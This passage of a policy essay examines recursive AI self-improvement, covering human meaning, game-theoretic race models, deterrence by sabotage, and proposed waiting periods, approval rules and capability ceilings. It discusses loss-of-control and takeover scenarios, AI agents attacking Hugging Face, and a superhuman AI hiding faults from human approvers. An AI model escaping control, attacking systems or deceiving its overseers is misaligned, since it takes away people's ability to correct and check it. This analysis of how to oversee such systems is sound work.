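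Lantz's *Go Lives*, an interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse, makes the win look a little less heroic. The organisers had toned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. In the second game, Shin also got through a very complicated corner fight because he had memorised the right replies from KataGo. Yet Morse found the match thrilling, and its sponsors want to hold one every year. People evidently still care when a human does something difficult, even if they know a machine does it better.

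The studies of Go measure how well people play, not whether playing means as much to them as it did. Lee's testimony suggests one answer to that question and Shin's suggests the opposite. Go is also a game, and nobody needed the result of a match even before 2016, so AlphaGo could not make the players' efforts useless in the way that a machine that cured diseases would make medical research useless.

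### Being needed by particular people

People often care who does something, not only how well it is done. A child may want her father to read the bedtime story even if a machine would read it better, and the machine can't replace him because part of what she wants is for him to be the one reading. Suppose the scientist studies leukaemia because her son has it. A machine could take over her research, and he would be better off if it did, but he would still need his mother to sit with him. Her care would matter even in deep redundancy. However, it would not replace the achievement she had hoped for, and this answer offers less to someone without family or close friends.

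Meaning also depends on people continuing to turn to one another, and many of their ties grow out of practical help. At software companies, AI is already making some of that help unnecessary. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, followed by interviews with 53 of them. Claude had become the first place they took questions they used to ask colleagues. One person estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that they now got better answers and learned faster. About half said they worked with their teams as much as before.

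The interviewees also disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called it "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another had expected to be scared or bored by now, but found that their real enjoyment came from what the code let them do. Automation seems to hurt people who love the activity far more than those who love the result. Survey respondents said that, on average, they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

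By May 2026, some remarks quoted in Anthropic's June essay were bleaker. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything works, "nothing I do matters", because the machine is better and faster than they will ever be. On days when everything breaks, the employee realises that they no longer know what they have been doing. They had apparently lost both the sense of being needed and their understanding of their own work. Another employee described the office as a gift economy of small favours, each of which created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each favour it does "a lost bid for human collaboration". *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports similar language from the company's head of engineering.

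These remarks show that such feelings exist, but not how common they are. Of the 132 people surveyed, 68 answered a general invitation and 64 were among 207 whom the team contacted directly, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous. The 2026 remarks come from internal discussions, and the company chose which to publish. Its staff are also unusual because they get the newest tools early and can tell themselves they are building something important. Goldman (2026), in *AI is boosting productivity*, found excitement as well as loss among other software developers, who were giddy at finishing in minutes what used to take days.

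### Worth that does not depend on being useful

Many religious people would say that the scientist has looked for her worth in the wrong place. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican offices issued in January 2025, says that people have dignity because they are created in the image of God. On this view, dignity doesn't depend on skill or success, so a more skilful machine can't reduce it. The note describes human intelligence as something people exercise through their bodies and in relationships with God and one another, and it treats AI as a product of that intelligence, not a rival form of it. It also warns that people who turn to AI for meaning will be disappointed, because only communion with God can satisfy that longing.

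This could console the scientist, because her life would be worth no less if a machine solved her problem in a second. It would be less help in deciding what to do with her days. The note seems to imply that dignity alone doesn't make up for having nothing useful to do, since it treats work as part of how people develop and serve one another, and says that technology should not aim to replace more and more of it.

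People without religious beliefs can accept part of this answer. Hardly anyone thinks a newborn baby or a person with a severe disability has less worth because they achieve less. But a person can have full human worth and still find their life empty, so the secular version does not answer Wolf's question. The religious version goes further, because worship and service offer something to love that technology could not make redundant.

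Someone whose child has leukaemia may have little patience with worries about machines taking meaning from human life. Very few people ever make a scientific discovery, but everyone gets ill, and the people who worry about losing meaning tend to be comfortable already. There is even some evidence that people in need don't lack meaning. In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analysed a Gallup survey of 132 countries and found that people in poor countries were less satisfied with their lives than people in rich ones, but more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, largely because they were more religious. The survey measured meaning with a single yes-or-no question, which can't reveal much about a life. But if the finding is right, meaning and comfort can move in opposite directions, and it would be monstrous to keep anyone poor or ill to preserve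 their sense of purpose.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who would delay a cure to protect scientists' vocation. It has less force once urgent needs are met. The sick children Clune mentions are a reason to develop AI until it can cure them. After that, what people are for would be as urgent as any other question left.

### What depends on having no limit

Most of the losses would come from any AI that surpassed people, even one with firm limits. AlphaGo ended human supremacy at Go without designing a successor, and Claude changed friendships at Anthropic while people still directed the research. An AI capped just above the best human scientists would permanently put Wolf's scientist in second place. Anyone who opposes unlimited self-improvement because it would take away their work should oppose much limited AI for the same reason.

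Deep redundancy requires much more capable technology, so a ceiling on AI self-improvement could prevent it and leave people with things they still have to do. But a ceiling set only to keep people useful would be hard to defend, because someone might suffer from a disease that AI could have cured. If builders set a ceiling for safety, the work it leaves to people is a welcome side effect.

Whether people can understand the discoveries depends more directly on the policy. Professional Go players had nearly two years to learn from the first free programs, and they already knew the game. If each AI replaced itself within a month, people would not have that long. If its ideas reached Conitzer's highest level, which people cannot grasp, more time would not help. People could still collect answers, but the scientist could no longer look forward even to understanding the solution to her problem.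 She could keep that hope for longer if AIs replaced themselves more slowly, and permanently if their abilities were capped at a level people can understand.

People can also keep a say in the future after machines surpass them, much as patients decide whether to have operations they could never perform. They lose that say if builders move from one generation of AI to the next without ever having to ask them. Better AI might make up for the loss of a job or a discovery, but it would not make up for this loss, because people would not have made the choice even if the AI chose more wisely than they would have.

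## Whether "someone else will do it" is a reason

Some people accept much of the case against unlimited self-improvement and still go ahead, because they expect others to do it anyway. Clune believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so he thinks the best thing he can do is work on it himself and make it as safe as possible. He respects people who refuse, but he wants those who care most about safety to do the work.

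Others worry about a rival. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

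Clune's argument requires that self-improving AI will come whatever he does, while the argument about China requires only that one rival would carry on. Both depend on how a sensible person should respond to what others are likely to do, which game theory studies.

### A game with two players

Conitzer models the choice as a game between two players, A and B, who could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and the other nothing. Each RSI process also causes expected damage r, which both players suffer in full. At first he assumes the damages add up, so if both start, each suffers 2r. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

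| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A refrains | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, so each should start if r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above 1/2. Conitzer works through three values of r.

| r | Both start | Only A starts | Neither starts |
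|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/2 | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | 0, 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players start and both end up better off than if neither had. At r = 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start they get −1/2 each instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. At r = 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither should start, even if the other already has. Conitzer says most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r much higher than that.

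He then makes the opposite assumption, that the damages don't add up at all. Perhaps RSI always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger. With r = 3/2, the results are:

| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A refrains | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to refrain, A should refrain too, and get 0 instead of −1/2. If A expects B to start, A should also start, and get −1/2 instead of −3/2. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. Both players start in one, and neither starts in the other, which is better for both.

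Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. If it is, a single candle on either side will burn down the whole house. A tenant living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour lights candles anyway, going without them doesn't protect the house, so the tenant might as well enjoy some too.

He finds this outcome crazy and can think of only one good explanation for how the tenants would end up there. They had always lit tiny, harmless candles, and they kept lighting candles when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems, and that may be the only reason they expect everyone to push ahead with RSI.

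### Between the two extremes

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere in between, but he doesn't work out those cases. The extension below, which is not in his paper, adds a number, k, for how much damage a second RSI process adds compared with the first. If k is 1, the second process adds as much damage as the first, and if k is 0, it adds none. When both players start, each suffers (1 + k)r.

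If the other player refrains, starting gives 1 − r and refraining gives 0, so starting is better when r is below 1. If the other player starts, joining in gives 1 − (1 + k)r and staying out gives −r, so joining is better when r is below 1/k. Both players prefer both starting to neither starting when 1 − (1 + k)r is above 0, which means r is below 1/(1 + k). These three thresholds divide the possible values of r into four ranges.

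| Range of r | With k = 1/2 | Best choice for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + k) | Below 2/3 | Start, and both gain |
| 1/(1 + k) to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Start, though both would gain if neither did (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 1 to 1/k | 1 to 2 | Do what the other does, though both would gain if neither started |
| Above 1/k | Above 2 | Refrain, whatever the other does |

For example, if k = 1/2 and r = 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −5/4 by joining in and −3/2 by staying out, so joining is slightly better. If the rival refrains, starting gives −1/2 and refraining gives 0. The third range disappears at k = 1 and the second at k = 0, which is why Conitzer found a different problem under each of his assumptions.

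The size of k depends on why RSI might go wrong. Suppose each of two processes has an independent 20% chance of destroying everything. The chance that at least one does so is 36%, or 1.8 times as high, so k is 0.8. If both would fail because of the same hidden flaw in the same training method, k is close to 0. AI companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, which suggests a lower k, but nobody has measured it.

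"Someone else will do it" changes the right choice in only one of the four ranges, where r is between 1 and 1/k. If r is below 1, a player should start whether or not the rival does. If r is above 1/k, the player should refrain even after the rival has started.

Anyone who gives this as their real reason therefore implies that RSI would not be worth starting if others held back. They should be eager for an agreement that everyone will hold back. Such an agreement would be fairly stable because, between 1 and 1/k, a side that expects the other to keep its promise loses by breaking its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by secretly breaking its promise.

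### Fear of a rival's victory

In Conitzer's game, a player who refrains loses nothing from the rival's success except through r. He says that adding another gain or loss from that success would not affect his argument, which is correct if the effect is the same whether or not the player also starts. But governments tend to think that their own superintelligence would protect them from a rival's. Suppose that when the rival starts, a player who refrains loses a further h and a player who also starts does not. Starting too is then better whenever r is below (1 + h)/k. With k = 1/2, increasing h from 0 to 1 raises that limit from 2 to 4.

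So a government that fears defeat could rationally join a race that it expects to be very harmful. But h doesn't affect the choice when the rival refrains, and starting is still worthwhile only if r is below 1. The fear of losing is therefore a reason to join a race that a rival has started, but not to start one.

Roussel and colleagues study a less symmetrical version, in which two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and one state may be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Both states may then want to pause, both may want to race, or each may want to do what the other does. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Opponents of an American moratorium have this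 outcome in mind.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. A mutual pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller or if the states are less certain that superintelligence can be built. The researchers also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, which would favour a pause. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which are weak guides to what a government facing a rival would do. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

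Players who are behind seem to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this from a game in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. In any single round, two players got 2 points each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe. The danger came only from risk that built up over the whole race. Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p was the risk at the end. Safe play was better for both once p was above about 13%, but players who judged each round separately would have missed this.

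*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a state that starts racing because its rival probably will may ensure that the rival does.

### Disagreement and larger numbers

Both players in Conitzer's game agree about r, but real developers disagree widely. Suppose k is 1/2, A believes r is 3/2, and B believes it is 3/4. B will start whatever A does. A knows this and should start too, because 3/2 is below 1/k, which is 2. A then expects each of them to get −5/4. A single optimist can therefore draw in people who think the whole enterprise is a mistake. Better evidence about r would help A a great deal if it persuaded B, so A would have good reason to share it.

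The risk grows with the number of developers. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. The excuse that someone else will do it also becomes more tempting. If nine RSI processes each have an independent 20% chance of destroying everything, the chance that at least one does is 87%, and a tenth raises it only to 89%. Each new developer can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk, even though together they make disaster very likely.

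Most of the people at risk are not players. A company may gain the full benefit of 1 but suffer only a small share of the damage, so its r could be far below 1 even when r for humanity is far above 1. Even if joining the race is in the company's interest, Häggström's demand for the consent of those at risk still applies.

### A more careful leader

Clune's argument compares his company with its competitors. If his company is more careful, its recursive self-improvement should carry less risk than theirs. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether his company's system would replace a more dangerous one or be added to it.

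Suppose a careless laboratory's RSI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a careful one's has a 10% chance. If the careful laboratory stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and both go ahead independently, the risk is 28%. If it succeeds first and prevents the careless one from going ahead, the risk is 10%. Joining therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of preventing the careless one is above 44%. Clune does not explain how his company would stop anyone else.

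A careful laboratory that joins the race would also have to stay ahead, which limits how careful it can be. If its safety checks take six months and the nearest competitor is three months behind, it must either skip some checks or lose the lead that was its reason for taking part. And if its work brings recursive self-improvement forward by a year, safety researchers have one year less to prepare.

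If someone else would have built the same system anyway, Clune bears little responsibility for the harm it does, but he can't take credit for many of the cures either. He can take credit only for what he does differently. He mentions methods that he and his colleagues have developed for automatically finding surprising capabilities and failures in leading models, so that developers can fix them. These could be very useful, but other companies could use them even if his own never built a self-improving system.

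### Rivals who can watch each other

Conitzer's players press a button once, while real companies can speed up, slow down and respond to one another for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen at any moment when the more capable firm is above the level that safety research has reached, but not when it is at or below that level. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

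Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety advances half as fast as they do. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so if it also brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both firms earn more by slowing down together.

Firms may not cooperate even when they would earn more together. When the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. When it is high, only pacing is stable. At intermediate risk, both are stable, as in the third range of the extended game. Pacing can last without any law or treaty because if one firm sprinted ahead, its rival would race to catch up. The first firm would gain only a temporary lead and put both in real danger. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

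Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best systems until release can build a larger lead before a rival responds. Outsiders who can see what firms are doing internally could therefore help them slow down, even without the power to punish anyone.

In this model, a firm that pauses can restart at any time, so pausing doesn't make it lose the lead permanently. But both firms always have the same top speed, while full RSI might keep making the leader faster, so a rival that started three months later might never catch up. The model therefore fits the present race, where people still limit the pace, better than a race in which RSI has already begun. The only loss from a disaster in the model is the firms' own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

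### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If two states cannot trust each other to hold back, they might use threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call voluntary moratoriums toothless, because armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally fire missiles at data centres.

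They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for something close to full RSI. They think loss of control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started one at full speed with present safeguards. They fear that officials facing defeat would accept a double-digit risk of that outcome. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

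Conitzer's game helps show when a threat like this would work. At r = 3/4, a player who starts alone gains only 1/4. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability s, stops the process before it does any good or harm, and destroys equipment worth 1/4 to the player. Starting is then worth (1 − s)/4 − s/4, which is negative if s is above 1/2, so a moderately reliable threat would be enough to deter the player. But if sabotage only stopped the project, the threat would not deter anyone, because a player who tried and failed would be no worse off than one who had never tried.

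Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have made much the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals threatened recursive self-improvement in particular.

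A limit on full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is hard to enforce, since a laboratory can reach it gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold is. Critics also fear that RSI could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years.

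In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). Delaney adds that whether the standoff lasted would depend on verification, because without it each side would be under pressure to break out first.

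A one-in-four chance is too low to rely on, and failure could mean war between nuclear powers. Delaney points out that people who favour deterrence should not want AI companies to have the very best cybersecurity, since rivals must be able to see and disrupt their projects. Yet Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep AI models away from terrorists, who could benefit from the same weaknesses. Deterrence may be better than an unrestrained race, but an agreement that both sides could check would be much safer than either.

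### Whether the belief makes itself true

If r is between 1 and 1/k, what a player should do depends on how likely the rival is to start. Call that probability q. Starting is worth 1 − r − qkr on average, and refraining is worth −qr. Starting is therefore better if

q > (r − 1)/((1 − k)r).

With r = 3/2 and k = 1/2, the threshold is 2/3. Two players who each think there is a 60% chance that the other will start should both refrain. If confident speeches about inevitability raise that estimate to 70%, both should start, even if the risk has not changed, and the prediction will come true.

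Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston objects more broadly that the claim is the latest version of an old belief that technology develops along a fixed course whatever people want.

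Belief can also hold a technology back. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

None of this proves that RSI is avoidable. A forecast can influence people and still be true for other reasons, and the companies pursuing RSI have many motives besides believing it is inevitable. The better evidence against inevitability is that people have often held back from technologies they had strong reasons to pursue.

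### Technologies that people held back

An essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, collects many examples of technologies that were abandoned or restricted. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. In the 1970s, biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then later resumed them under rules.

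People easily overlook such cases because abandoned plans, unlike the weapons that exist, are mentioned mainly in footnotes. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. That was why some projects ended, but others ended because of cost or political infighting. Only a few seem to have ended mainly because people worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

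Societies have sometimes given up large benefits by not pursuing a technology. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the losses in three cases. By avoiding nuclear power, some countries together lose between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth trillions of dollars a year by the middle of the century. These figures are very rough, but they make it hard to argue that societies always do whatever is profitable. They also suggest that societies sometimes hold back when they shouldn't, so the examples are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is wise.

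AI differs from most of these technologies in ways that make restraint harder. Each improvement in AI brings in money that pays for the next, while a half-finished nuclear weapon earns nothing. Many companies are working on AI, so no single government department can cancel it. The world became safer when most countries gave up nuclear weapons, even though a few did not, but with RSI, one developer that carries on might cause the catastrophe the others were trying to avoid.

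Few organisations can attempt recursive self-improvement (RSI) now. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* observes that inventing something takes a rare combination of skills, money and institutions, while copying it is much easier. Regulators can therefore prevent an invention more easily than they can stop it from spreading. If this applies to AI, restraint is easiest before anyone has shown that full RSI works. A developer that goes first to keep RSI away from careless people would also show them that it can be done.

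Even if a developer is right that its rivals will go ahead anyway, that is a reason only to keep up with them, not to continue after they stop. The developer could publicly promise to observe a ceiling or an approval requirement for as long as its competitors verifiably did the same. If it is telling the truth about its motives, it would give up very little by making this promise. If it refuses even when its rivals' compliance could be checked, it probably has some other reason for wanting no limit, and should have to defend that reason instead.

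## Limits that could be set, from a waiting period to a ban

A developer that promises to hold back for as long as its rivals do needs terms that the rivals can check. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay before each new model helps to build the next, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Others would require human approval at each step or ban superintelligence outright. A laboratory could obey any one of these limits and still break another. For example, it could wait three months between generations and then let AI build the next one without human approval.

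### Slowing each generation down

In September, Amodei had already called for a slower pace, for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

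Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out, the law would require developers of the most capable AI to:

1. assess the risks when they start training a model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it;
2. submit to tests and audits by a government body or a licensed third party, with officials able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
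3. admit independent evaluators with employee-like access;
4. wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones;
5. meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability, or have officials stop its training or use.

The fourth principle is the one aimed directly at full RSI. Its waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Amodei's essay compares the wait to a "control rod" in a reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic is meanwhile trying a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

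Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per generation so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. If Claude is six generations from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, the waits would delay that point by 84 days.

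The table extends his arithmetic to the waits that Amodei wants the law to require. It also shows what happens if the previous model keeps doing research during the wait, at half the speed of the new one. The last column gives the most times a year that a new model could finish its wait and help build a successor, which then has to wait too.

| Wait per generation | Time added over six generations | Time added if the old model keeps working | Most turns of the loop in a year |
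|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 4 |

The third column is closer to what would happen, because a laboratory can do a lot while it waits. Its staff can plan the next model with help from older versions of Claude. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will also use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days. If the new model does research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the next generation by only w × (1 − 1/s) days. Häggström gets 84 days by assuming no progress during the waits, an assumption he calls optimistic.

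A fixed wait matters more as the rest of AI development speeds up. If each generation takes six months, even a complete 14-day halt lengthens it by only about 8%. If AI cut that time to one month, the same halt would add nearly half, and a 90-day halt would make each generation take four times as long. Ord showed that runaway growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero, which is impossible if every generation includes a fixed wait. The wait therefore guards best against the fastest scenarios. However, it doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and if a single generation improves enough to escape control, 90 days' notice may not help much.

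A company that waits alone can lose its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's remark that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Waits of 90 days could use up such a lead within a generation or two of models, which probably explains why he offers 14 days now and wants a law for the rest. Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). This plan depends mostly on raising awareness, because if a rival is three months behind and keeps going, Anthropic's stopping alone gains the world about three months.

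Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports both this delay and the 14-day waiting period, which it says could grow over time. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others are to follow. The six-week delay is three times as long as the new waiting period, but only the waiting period would recur.

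To catch a company that broke the rule, an inspector would need records of which model worked on which job, and would have to judge what each job was for. The purpose can be hard to judge, because a method that keeps an AI to its instructions over a week-long task makes it both safer and a better researcher. A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as a significant advance. Lawmakers could close that gap by comparing each model with the last one that went through the full wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

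All this depends on the evaluators inside the companies. Amodei takes the idea of embedding them from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain companies, since a company could write one report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment elsewhere.

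### Keeping a person in the decision

A waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but it doesn't require anyone to approve what happens next. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed in Beijing on several "red lines" for AI. One was that an AI must not be able to copy itself or make itself better unless people have explicitly agreed to this and help to do it. They counted creating a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

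The word "able" makes this limit stricter than an approval requirement. A laboratory whose AI could build a successor alone would break the limit even if the AI always asked permission. Amodei says that no AI can build a successor alone yet, but that one may be able to soon.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, almost a year after that deadline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants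 human control "at every level" of AI development, and that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If so, approvers would often decide without the evidence they need. They could refuse, but the approval requirement would then work as a ban until the techniques improved.

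OpenAI called in September 2026 for developers to make a safety case before they continue a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The builders would have to show why work should go on, and it would stop if they couldn't, so an approver who wanted to stop would not have to out-argue the AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants developers to agree on how to look for holes in one another's safety cases. Such checks would help if AI wrote the first draft of the case, as it probably would.

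Human approval takes as long as a serious review does, and at Anthropic review is already the slow step, but it preserves the chance to say no. A missing signature would plainly show that a company had broken the rule, but a signature alone wouldn't show whether the review had been careful. An inspector could test the approvers by slipping in proposals for successors with known faults. Approvers who catch half of such faults would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so a few trials would expose a review that had become a formality. The trials would be a weaker test of whether approvers could catch faults that a superhuman AI had hidden on purpose, since people would have to invent the planted ones.

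The companies would also have to decide which step needs the signature. Conitzer notes that there may never be a single moment when someone starts RSI, but that people could create one by clearly defining a red line. A laboratory drifting into full RSI would then at least have to cross that line.

### A ceiling that can rise

Even good approvers could be unable to judge an AI that became too strange, which is a reason to limit capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as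 calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

How much a limit set "relative to people" would restrict AI depends partly on whether it means people with or without AI. If it means people without AI, the limit rises slowly, because human brains change slowly. If it means people with the best AI tools, every improvement in AI also raises the limit, so it would hardly restrict AI.

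A ceiling also needs a measure, and OpenAI's Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 2, for example, means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's own codebase. The middle column below converts his figures back to perplexity, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

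| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Small differences in prediction have come with very large differences in ability, and nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder to check for alignment. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until monitoring reaches a definite milestone. That milestone could be a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks this is urgent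 because AI might produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it has just produced in mathematics.

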